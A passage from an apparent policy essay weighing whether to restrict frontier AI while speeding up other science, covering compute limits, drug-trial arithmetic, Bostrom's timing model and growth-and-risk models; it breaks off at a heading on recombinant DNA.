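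Aguirre bases his proposed rules on a system's capability, generality and autonomy, and he worries most about systems that are high in all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A model that only answers questions can be general and highly capable, but it doesn't act by itself. Makers of a system with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm it does even if nobody proves carelessness. In some cases executives would be personally liable. Companies could avoid this by showing that their system lacks one of the properties or is controllable. His proposed limits on computing are a backstop to these liability rules.

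MIRI's limit is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. Its researchers set it low as a precaution because nobody knows how much computing it takes to produce a dangerous model. Two strong models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, each used four or five times as much computing as MIRI's draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train better ones with that much computing.

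Many narrow tools would fit under even this limit. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, which is a little over 10^20 FLOP and far below the 10^22 at which MIRI would start monitoring. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, though the treaty's technical body could authorise special runs for medical purposes. Any group with more than 16 top-end AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would also have to move them into a monitored facility. A well-funded university laboratory may own about that many, so some chemists would have to work under the treaty's controls.

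A limit on training computation can separate general models from narrow ones only while general models need far more computing, and that gap is closing. Each year, developers need about a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same ability. If research continued freely, MIRI's limit would have to fall from 10^24 to about 10^22 FLOP within four years to rule out models of the same ability, and after eight years it would be close to what AlphaFold used. A regulator could then no longer tell a protein tool from a general model by counting FLOP. This is MIRI's reason for restricting research as well as training. Stricter controls on research would let the computing limit stay high enough to allow narrow tools for longer, but those controls are also the part of the treaty most likely to slow other fields.

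The three properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre admits that pushing hard on one tends to raise the others, and that a very capable general model may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. Even a seemingly narrow task like driving requires a good deal of general knowledge to handle unusual situations on the road. He suggests that a developer might split a fixed computing budget equally between general training and one speciality, which would produce a superhuman specialist with roughly human common sense. Scientists would find such a system very useful, but it would hardly be narrow.

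### What narrow tools have done, and what general ones have

Breast screening provides the best evidence for narrow AI. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared the usual reading of scans by two radiologists with reading by radiologists using an AI built for mammograms, not a frontier model. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found that screening with the AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with the AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that the AI cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent.

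Narrow AI does well at reading mammograms and predicting protein shapes because researchers had large collections of examples with known answers and knew exactly what they wanted the machine to predict. Much of science doesn't meet these conditions.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's general model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The people who maintain Lean certified it the next day, after several independent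 checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed the result with computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude also writes software and answers letters, and nobody had built it specifically to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

A less famous example, from physics, may matter more day to day. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers first looked wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

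These results weaken the claim that narrow tools could provide nearly everything people want from AI. If governments had frozen training at the 2024 level, mathematicians would probably still not have the proof. Aguirre replies that science already has millions of clever people, who need better tools more than they need rivals. This is less convincing now that AI can outpace a professional mathematician on his own problem.

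A halt that began now would not take these models away, because MIRI's draft lets people keep running existing ones. But the draft concedes that if a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how companies train its successors. The later a halt comes, the more likely it is to restrict tools that scientists already rely on.

Matthew Barnett, who wants AI to go faster, thinks the distinction between safe tools and dangerous agents is fundamentally mistaken. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general agents that can stand in for workers in many jobs. He gives the example of the MRI scanner, which more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced. The scanner also needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium, that medical researchers could not have built. He argues that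 better medical AI alone would likewise not be enough to cure cancer or reverse ageing. In his view, general agents are risky for the same reason that they are useful, and nobody can remove the risk without also removing the usefulness.

He is right that the two go together at the top end, but his example also weakens his argument. If progress in medicine is held up by factories, supply chains and hospitals, then the benefits of suddenly abundant intelligence will be delayed by them too. Fields in which new ideas can be checked quickly would lose the most from a halt. A computer can verify a proof overnight, and a physicist can test a calculation in an afternoon. By contrast, the Swedish researchers recruited women in 2021 and 2022 and published their main results in 2026, because they had to wait to see who developed cancer and no model could have given them equally certain results sooner.

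### A drug that takes ten years

Some invented figures make the difference clearer. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven years to test.

| | Discovery | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Discovery ten times as fast | 0.3 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Testing twice as fast | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Both | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

Doubling the speed of testing saves more time than a tenfold improvement in discovery, and patients would still wait seven years even if discovery were instant. This is reassuring for someone who wants medicines sooner but fears AGI, since they already support faster trials.

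The two changes also work better together. Faster discovery saves 2.7 years and faster testing saves 3.5, whether or not the other happens. But those 2.7 years are 27 per cent of today's wait, and 42 per cent of the wait in a country that had already reformed its trials. The benefit of faster discovery probably depends on trial reform even more than the table shows, because hospitals can run only so many trials at once. If chemists produced ten times as many promising molecules, most of them would join a queue. AI could also help with testing. Most drugs fail in human trials, so a model that doubled the success rate would halve the number companies have to try on people for each one that works.

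Narrow tools might provide a good part of the gain. If they made discovery three times as fast and governments halved testing time, the drug would arrive after 4.5 years, compared with 3.8 years with the help of frontier AI. Holding back frontier AI would then delay each drug by about eight months.

The result changes when nobody knows where to look for a treatment. For a disease such as Alzheimer's, discovery might take 30 years rather than three. Reforming the trials would then cut the total only from 37 years to 33.5, while tenfold faster discovery would cut it to ten. With both trial reform and faster discovery, the wait would be 13.5 years using narrow tools and 6.5 using frontier AI. A halt could therefore delay treatments by months or by most of a decade, depending on how many diseases still need a discovery and how many need a trial, and nobody has a good count.

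Software is a real example of this pattern. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code was evidently only one stage, and people still had to decide what to build, review the code and find users. If coding took a little over a third of production time, a 180 per cent increase in coding speed alone would raise output by about 30 per cent. Software has no regulator like the one that approves drugs, so much of the delay comes from ordinary organisations rather than from law.

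### How much of American growth rests on AI?

A country that held back frontier AI would also lose some of the money that companies spend on it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. He found that without that investment, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent.

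Other estimates are much lower. The Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis attributed about 39 per cent of growth in the first three quarters of 2025 to AI-related investment. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the year's contribution close to zero, because the United States imports so many of the chips and servers that the spending mostly raises output in Taiwan and South Korea. Furman's figure also includes computers and software that have little to do with AI.

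If AI spending stopped, growth elsewhere would make up some of the loss. Furman himself pointed out that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom, and he guessed very roughly that extra growth elsewhere might have made up half the difference. Supporters of the except-AGI position can cite that estimate, since homebuilders and factory owners are among the people hurt most by high interest rates and electricity prices. Still, a sudden halt would hurt the economy before other investment had time to replace what was lost.

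These estimates measure the building of data centres, not the gains in wealth from using AI, which continue as long as existing models keep running. *Keep The Future Human* quotes Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind, as saying that models of GPT-4's generation were enough to power 20 or 30 years of strong growth even without larger ones. That is one person's guess, but the lag between coding and releases at least supports the idea that firms have plenty left to learn about the AI they already have. A limit on training would let them keep learning, and companies would still have reason to build data centres to serve them. A limit on the supply of chips would slow both the learning and the building.

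### The people who would die waiting

The strongest argument against any delay is about people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He compares the choice to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

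Bostrom's paper is surprising because his 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence. He counts only the interests of existing people. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that, if superintelligence goes well, medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies an average of about 1,400 more years. If the chance that AI kills everyone is x, launching it gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 per cent.

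This argument depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 per cent.

Bostrom does not recommend launching at such odds. In his next model people can wait while safety research lowers the risk, and the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of extinction today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is the present death rate (1 in 40 a year) and m₁ is the death rate after success (1 in 1,400). Suppose the risk is now 20 per cent and research removes a fifth of what remains each year. The formula then gives a delay of 3.2 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 10 per cent. If research removes only a twentieth each year, the answer is to launch at once, because people would be dying faster than the odds improved. Bostrom finds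 long delays worthwhile only when the risk starts very high and falls at a middling pace.

Faster progress in ordinary medicine would lengthen the best delay. If the death rate before AGI were half what it is now, the best delay in the same example would nearly double, to 6.2 years. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years without AGI, they might sensibly wait 50 years for AGI, since fewer people would die in that time than now die in ten years. He doubts that such a breakthrough will come quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials. Supporters of the except-AGI position want to shorten those trials, so by Bostrom's reasoning their success would make a longer delay worthwhile.

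His practical advice for now goes the other way. He thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers have an AGI to study, so he would hurry to that point and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could misfire, such as producing rules that slow useful applications without addressing the real danger, or a short moratorium becoming a permanent ban. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

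Critics on the forum LessWrong expected people to quote *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied there that he was not arguing for a view that counts only existing people, though it might be one part of a more plausible ethics. Critics also objected that his simplest model favours a policy that would almost certainly kill everyone, because people would live enormously long lives in the few cases where it succeeds. Bostrom answered that the 97 per cent figure shows what would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He agrees that few people would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. When he allows for that reluctance, the best delays grow longer, though not dramatically.

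The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects more strongly in *Full speed ahead*, calling accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he could be affected by a few years' delay in medicine, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He disagrees with Bostrom partly about how dangerous the next few years are, and a model of life expectancy can't settle that question.

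Matthew Barnett would accept a one-year delay for a large cut in risk, but not a ten-year delay for a small one. He says a decade's delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. At Bostrom's daily figure, about 620 million people would die in ten years, and the delay would be to blame only for the deaths that AGI could have prevented. About five million of the people who die each year are children under five, and most of them die of things doctors already know how to prevent or treat, so they need clinics and money more than discoveries.

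That still leaves a very large number of people, most of them old. Aguirre calls slower cures "a real cost" and argues that if humanity waits until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. That is true of the young, but more than a quarter of Americans aged 80 die within five years, compared with about one in a hundred of those aged 30, so far more of the old would miss the benefits after a five-year halt. Bostrom writes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He acknowledges that many old people would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but some of the young would want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

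## Would speeding up everything else bring AGI or other dangers sooner?

AI companies buy electricity, chips, land and skilled labour in the same markets as everyone else. Supporters of the except-AGI position want governments to make most of these things cheaper and more plentiful, which would also make it easier to build AGI. People who fear AGI make this objection, and Eliezer Yudkowsky raised it more than a decade ago.

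### Is slower growth safer?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, thought that faster economic growth made it more likely that somebody would build an unfriendly superintelligence before researchers learned to build a friendly one. FAI is short for "friendly AI", his name at the time for a superintelligence with good goals. He expected the future to depend on which came first. He had grown up believing that economic growth accounted for most of the difference between modern life and the Middle Ages, and he still thought it was good for a world without AGI.

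He saw safety research as like a long mathematical proof, in which each step depends on the one before, so hiring ten times as many people would not finish it in a tenth of the time. People who didn't care about safety could build an AI from many separate pieces and would gain more from raw computing power. He therefore thought extra money would speed up AI development more than safety research. He would have preferred unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

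Yudkowsky anticipated the replies that growth gives charities more money for safety, produces more geniuses and might bring forward ways of making people smarter. He answered that AI developers would also get more money and more geniuses, and would make better use of them. He asked whether a decent person should take up chances to help growth or avoid them, and he felt inhibited about publishing his own ideas for raising a country's growth. He did not propose shrinking the economy on purpose, which he thought would achieve little and might backfire.

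Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* that the argument needed many claims to all be true, and he put the chance of that below 1 per cent. Yudkowsky objected that anything can look improbable if you break one route to it into many steps and ignore the other routes. Another reader thought an extra dollar would do more for safety research, which had hardly any money, than for semiconductor research, which had plenty. Others feared that people in a stagnant country would become more bitter and take more technological risks to get growth back.

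Events since 2013 suggest that overall economic growth has little influence on AI progress. The American economy has grown by a little over 2 per cent a year, much as before. Yet in 2012 researchers trained a landmark image-recognition network on two gaming graphics cards, and a decade later OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4. Investors paid for that increase because they expected AI to be profitable, and they could have done so in a slower economy. A reform that raised growth by half a percentage point would probably have little effect on when AGI arrives, but one that made chips or power easier to get could have a larger effect.

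### A race with invented numbers

Suppose AGI needs 50 units of work and preparation for it (safety research, effective rules and defences against misuse) needs 60. Both advance by 5 units a year, so AGI arrives after ten years and the world is ready after twelve. The table shows what happens when the speeds change.

| | AGI arrives | Preparation ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 10 years | 12 years | AGI 2 years too early |
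| Both 25% faster | 8 | 9.6 | AGI 1.6 years too early |
| AI 25% faster, preparation 10% faster | 8 | 10.9 | AGI 2.9 years too early |
| Only preparation 25% faster | 10 | 9.6 | Ready with 0.4 years to spare |
| AI 10% slower, preparation 25% faster | 11.1 | 9.6 | Ready with 1.5 years to spare |

Speeding up AI and preparation equally doesn't change which comes first, though it shortens the time the world spends unprepared. Yudkowsky feared something like the third row, in which growth speeds up AI more than preparation.

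If only preparation speeds up, it finishes before AGI arrives, but by a narrow margin. Preparation then takes 9.6 years, and AGI takes longer than that only if AI work stays below about 5.2 units a year, roughly 4 per cent above its present pace. That is a sixth of the 25 per cent speed-up, so if a larger share spreads to AI, AGI comes first again.

Restraining AI directly leaves much more room for a speed-up in other fields to spill over into AI. If governments first slow AI work by 10 per cent, AI could pick up more than 60 per cent of the speed-up before AGI came first again. Someone who wants to accelerate other fields therefore has good reason to want AI restricted beforehand.

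The example is also a warning to supporters of the position. New flats and faster drug trials contribute hardly anything to the 60 units of preparation. Secure software and better pandemic defences contribute some, as would smarter safety researchers if Yudkowsky and Soares's plan worked. The rest of the programme is worthwhile for other reasons, so the only question here is how much it would speed up AGI or other dangers.

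### Power, chips and people

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI*. The agency expected this to more than double by 2030. But electricity is a small part of the cost of building a frontier model. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that energy made up 2 to 6 per cent of the total in 2024, with most of the rest going on chips and staff. Halving the price of power would therefore cut the cost of a model by 3 per cent at most.

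For AI companies, getting connected to the grid is a bigger problem than the price of electricity. In November 2025 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said the company risked having chips in stock that it could not plug in. A reform that connected new customers to the grid in one year rather than five would help AI companies much more than cheaper electricity would, unless the reform put other customers first.

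AI companies have also become important customers for nuclear power. In September 2024 Constellation Energy agreed to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years. Google made a similar 25-year deal in October 2025 for a closed plant in Iowa. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements covering up to 6.6 gigawatts, equal to about a fifteenth of current American nuclear capacity. One of President Trump's May 2025 nuclear orders also aimed to power AI data centres with advanced reactors.

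These deals are awkward for people who want more reactors but no AGI. Three Mile Island's surviving reactor closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and it is returning because an AI company will pay for its power. A halt to frontier AI would not cancel the contracts, since companies would still need electricity to run existing models, but it might discourage new ones.

New nuclear reactors take a long time to build, which limits how much they could speed up AGI. The two newest at Vogtle took more than a decade to go from licence to operation. If AGI is likely within five or ten years, most of the power from a licensing reform passed now would arrive too late to bring it sooner. Gas turbines, solar panels, batteries and faster grid connections can all add power within a few years, so they would do more to speed up AGI.

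Chips leak the most, because AI companies can turn extra chips directly into larger training runs and more experiments. Growth in the supply also shortens the delay that a restriction buys. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI, includes a formula for this. Suppose companies devote a share x₀ of a growing stock of resources to AI research and would reach some milestone after t years. If a government makes them cut the share to x, they reach it after t′ years, where

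e^(γt′) − 1 = (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γt) − 1)

Here ε measures how strongly progress responds to research resources, and γ is ε times the growth rate of those resources. Suppose ε is 1, the milestone is three years away and a government halves the share. If the resources double every year, the right-hand side is 2 × (8 − 1) = 14, and companies reach the milestone after 3.9 years, a delay of about eleven months. If the resources grow by only 20 per cent a year, the same cut delays the milestone by 23 months.

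A country that makes chips and power abundant could therefore halve the value of its own restriction on AI. It can avoid this by limiting the amount of computing used for research instead of the share of all computing, since a fixed limit does not loosen as chips and power grow. MIRI's draft treaty takes that approach by capping the computing used in each training run.

Skilled immigration is harder to judge. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that favours immigration, reported in 2023 that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of 43 leading American AI companies. Visas mostly move such people between countries, so the effect on AGI depends on how much more they achieve in the United States than they would have at home. Visa officials could in principle favour nurses and construction engineers over people hired to train frontier models, but this would also keep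 out some safety researchers, who have much the same skills as those who train the models.

Faster progress in housing would probably do the least to bring AGI sooner. Cheaper homes in San Francisco would help AI companies recruit, but those companies can already pay employees enough to outbid other tenants.

### The same dangers, only sooner?

Faster progress might also bring forward dangers other than AGI. Christiano (2014), in *On progress and prosperity*, argued that speeding everything up makes little difference to the distant future, because growth can't continue forever and people will eventually live at roughly the same level whenever humanity reaches it. He still thought society greatly underrates how much growth does for people alive now and for their children. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with that of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more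 pleasant and later events would have come a hundred years earlier.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to danger. He argued that humanity itself would cause almost any event that could permanently ruin its prospects, so faster progress brings the dangers and the defences forward at almost the same rate. He therefore considered the order of discoveries about ten times as important as their overall speed. One reader objected that asteroids and other natural disasters don't depend on technological progress, and that a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a thousand years. Christiano thought the yearly risk was lower, and that a slight speed-up could reduce it only slightly.

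Whether speed matters depends on the kind of danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world is vulnerable to it. A step risk comes from a single event, such as switching on the first superintelligence.

Suppose humanity has to pass through ten levels of technology, spends a year at each and faces a 1 per cent chance of destruction every year. It has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving. If it moves twice as fast, it spends five years in danger and its chance rises to about 95 per cent. But if the 1 per cent risk comes from inventing each level's technology, the chance is about 90 per cent at any speed.

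### Growing out of danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, developed the idea that growth can be protective. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, wrote the yearly chance of catastrophe, called the hazard rate, as

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

where C is the world's total consumption, H is its total output of safety goods, such as pollution controls and secure laboratories, and δ̄ is a constant. If ε is larger than β, doubling both consumption and safety makes the world more dangerous.

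But people can change this balance. As in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, richer people value extra consumption less and survival more, so they move workers and scientists into safety. For moderate values of ε, the hazard rate rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the early years riskier but gets the world to the safe years sooner, and even a short period of stagnation could lower the odds of survival. If ε is much larger than β and research runs into steeply diminishing returns, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

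The economist Philip Trammell joined Aschenbrenner for a revised version. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let society consume only a fraction x of what its technology, A, allows. The hazard rate becomes

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

with β larger than both α and 1. Take α as 1 and β as 2, and suppose technology doubles. If people consume the same fraction as before, their consumption doubles and so does the danger. If they cut the fraction by 40 per cent, they still consume 20 per cent more than before, and the danger falls by 28 per cent (2 × 0.6² = 0.72). Better technology can thus give people more wealth and more safety together if they are willing to give up part of the gain. They might do so by banning a risky way of making something or by paying for pandemic detection.

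Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) went further in the next version. They conclude that standing still is not safe, because some dangerous technologies already exist, and that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may well be high. The newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) called the paper required reading amid debate over whether slowing progress is responsible.

The model gives less support to speeding up AI than that might suggest, because the 2024 version assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counter-example in which the hazard rate is technology multiplied by a safety factor that improves on a fixed timetable, (1 + t)^(−2). If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk over all time is finite and humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5,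 the total risk is infinite and the chance of surviving is zero. AI would fit this case if companies sped it up while safety research kept to its own pace, as Yudkowsky feared.

They also treat the risk of making new technologies separately from the risk of having them. If each experiment carries a fixed danger, going faster only changes when a disaster would happen, and stopping before the most dangerous experiment is safer. A supporter of the except-AGI position can therefore accept most of their argument and regard AGI as the experiment to stop before.

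The hazard rate falls in the model because someone weighs consumption against safety for the whole world. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that this result applies while humans are still in charge, and that a lack of coordination could prevent it. Rival AI companies are a good example of poor coordination.

The time scale is also a problem. A reader of *Existential risk and economic growth*, a forum post on the 2019 draft, pointed out that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the next hundred years, with the benefit coming later. If AGI arrives within twenty years, faster growth will only have raised the risk by then. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* that the most worrying risks come from new technology, not consumption. Buying more furniture doesn't make an engineered virus more deadly. The 2024 version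 ties risk to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands his criticism of the earlier draft.

Delaying AGI also means living longer with other dangers that a superintelligence might remove. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by one percentage point. Natural disasters add about 0.0001 points of risk for each year of waiting. For man-made dangers other than AI, estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord imply about a one in fifteen chance of catastrophe this century, or 0.08 per cent a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes about twelve times as much risk as it adds. If faster biology made engineered pandemics much more likely, each year of waiting would add more risk.

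### Is faster biology worth the risk?

Clancy, who runs Coefficient Giving's abundance and growth fund, built a model to answer this question. He compares a world that continues science with one that pauses it for a year. In the model, the extra year of science eventually makes everyone 0.25 per cent richer and slightly healthier, but the average person waits about 74 years for this, because a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and the technology takes another 54 to spread around the world.

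The harm from faster science can come much sooner. Clancy assumes that in about 15 years small groups will become able to engineer deadly viruses, starting a "time of perils" in which everyone faces an extra yearly chance d of dying in an engineered pandemic. The extra year of science brings this period forward by a year.

He first explains the trade-off with the example of a parent whose child is born as the perils begin. The extra year has a probability d of killing the child, which would also prevent the grandchild's birth, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The benefits arrive in time for the grandchild, whose life becomes about 0.13 per cent better through higher income and 0.26 per cent better through better health. The expected loss equals the gain when d is about 0.2 per cent.

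The full model counts everybody and values a year of life at 2 + ln(y/y₀), where y is income and y₀ is income today. Clancy also allows for a 2 per cent chance each year that something like transformative AI makes past trends useless as a guide. The table shows how much good a dollar spent on science does, compared with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Extra yearly chance of death (d) | Simple model | With more realistic health gains |
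|---|---|---|
| None | 331 times | 69 times |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 326 | 68 |
| 0.0385% (biosecurity experts) | 239 | 48 |
| Break-even value of d | 0.15% | 0.13% |

The simple model assumes that science raises population growth permanently. The more realistic one assumes that births stay constant and medicine runs out of easy gains. It gives a figure of about 70, which Alexander Berger uses in choosing grants. Clancy settles on about 60.

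Both forecasts come from a tournament in which superforecasters, generalists with good records of predicting near-term events, debated with specialists. Covid-19 killed about 0.1 per cent of humanity in 2021. The superforecasters' figure is equivalent to another such year every 48 years, and the experts' figure to one every two and a half years. To reach the break-even rate of 0.15 per cent a year, engineered pandemics would have to kill 1 per cent of humanity every six and a half years. So as long as civilisation survives, faster science is worthwhile even if the experts' more pessimistic forecast is right.

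Considering extinction changes the conclusion, because extinction also eliminates everything that might have come later. The superforecasters' answers imply a yearly extinction risk of about one in 625,000 once the perils begin, and the experts' answers imply one in 4,375. Using the experts' figure, Clancy finds that society should pause science if the future after the present era is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's current wellbeing. With the superforecasters' figure, the threshold is roughly 20,000 to 90,000 years. Someone who expects humanity to flourish for another 5,000 years would therefore favor a pause only if they believed the experts' estimate.

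Clancy gives the superforecasters' estimate a 75 per cent chance of being closer to the truth. Forecasters who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to expect less danger. The people most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of disaster from asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests general pessimism more than special knowledge. In an older study, biosecurity experts and futurists expected between one and five biological attacks by particular groups from 2013 to 2022, and there was one.

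These are reasonable grounds for leaning towards the superforecasters, but one decade of attacks is very little evidence about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and only 14 biosecurity experts took part in the tournament. Berger and Oehlsen also report that Clancy's colleagues on the foundation's biosecurity team think the forecasts badly underestimate the risks of the coming decades, a view Berger and Oehlsen consider unusually plausible.

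Even if the experts are right, faster science may not be harmful. Clancy gives a 50 per cent chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and a 50 per cent chance that faster science would get the world through the dangerous period sooner. Medical researchers quickly turned to AIDS and Covid-19, and they would probably do the same after a first engineered outbreak. Multiplying his odds (25 × 50 × 50 per cent) gives about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. That could still be enough to oppose faster science for someone who thinks the future is enormously valuable. Clancy declines to calculate whether it should be, because he distrusts models so far from experience.

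If the instructions for a terrible virus are already scattered through published papers, the obstacle is the skill needed to use them, which better AI could supply. Slowing AI would then delay the danger, while pausing biology would protect nobody. This possibility matters a great deal for the except-AGI position. Clancy left the risks of AI itself out of his model because companies drive AI progress, while most basic biology happens in universities.

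### Paying for protection along with discovery

The physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that anyone can speed up only the good part of science. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he argues that a deeper understanding of the world gives individuals and small groups more power to improve it and to damage it. Quantum mechanics led to modern materials, computer chips and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. Berger and Oehlsen quote him as saying that nobody could have had those benefits without the harm.

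His greatest fear is what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that would let a few ordinary people cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today, but experts can't easily rule out what they don't yet understand. Admiral William Leahy, for example, had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, yet he was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. Some recipes might be almost impossible to defend against, and then the only protection would be to suppress the research that leads to them.

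Nielsen's argument applies to all of science, so it could justify slowing every field, but he doesn't draw that conclusion. People have coped fairly well with the dangers of technology so far, and he says he would probably leave the problem to later generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon. He expects superintelligence to greatly speed up dangerous discoveries. Even a perfectly obedient one would worry him, because a dictator or a doomsday cult could give it orders. He also warns that technologies for enhancing human intelligence may create new opportunities for misuse, which is a problem for people who see enhancement as the safe alternative to AGI.

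Coefficient Giving's grants for improving how science works should lead to better medicines, but they might also bring engineered pandemics closer. To offset this risk, about 20 per cent of the money goes to work that also helps biosecurity, even if that work is not the best available for the purpose. Berger and Oehlsen believe this is enough for the grants as a whole to reduce biological risk, but they present that as a judgement, not a calculation.

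Clancy's model gives a rough idea of how effective the 20 per cent would have to be. The time of perils lasts about 50 years on average, so starting it a year early makes it 2 per cent longer. To keep the total risk of extinction from rising, the foundation's grants would have to make each dangerous year about 2 per cent safer for every year they speed up science. Clancy estimates that an ordinary year of science lowers the ordinary risk of death by only 0.26 per cent. Biosecurity work would therefore have to be about eight times as effective against engineered viruses as science in general is against disease.

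## Has one technology been slowed while the rest moved on?

Governments and scientists have often tried to hold back one technology while leaving others alone. Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that humanity will acquire every important capability unless science nearly stops. If he is right, such attempts can only delay a technology.

If a government cuts funding for one line of research, scientists elsewhere still improve their instruments and general understanding, until a small group can finish the neglected work cheaply. AI could follow this pattern quickly. If the computing needed to reach a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1 million in a little over six years.

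The conjecture could be false. Some capabilities may be too difficult to develop however long people try, and people may never build some things they could. Even if it is true, people don't have to use every capability they gain. Biologists have known how to clone mammals since the 1990s, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has produced a cloned baby.

In his later paper on the vulnerable world, Bostrom called giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising". It would mean ending invention almost everywhere, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. But he thinks avoiding particular directions of research can be sensible. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a small, efficient enrichment plant would make bombs easier to build, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that. He also expects delay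 to help when people use the time to build defences, or when society is getting better at handling dangerous inventions.

Someone who accepts the conjecture should therefore judge a restriction by how long it holds. Supporters of the except-AGI position also need neighbouring fields to keep growing while it holds. Growth doesn't prove that the restriction was harmless, since a field might have grown faster without it, but a field that shrinks or moves abroad is a bad sign.

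### Recombinant DNA

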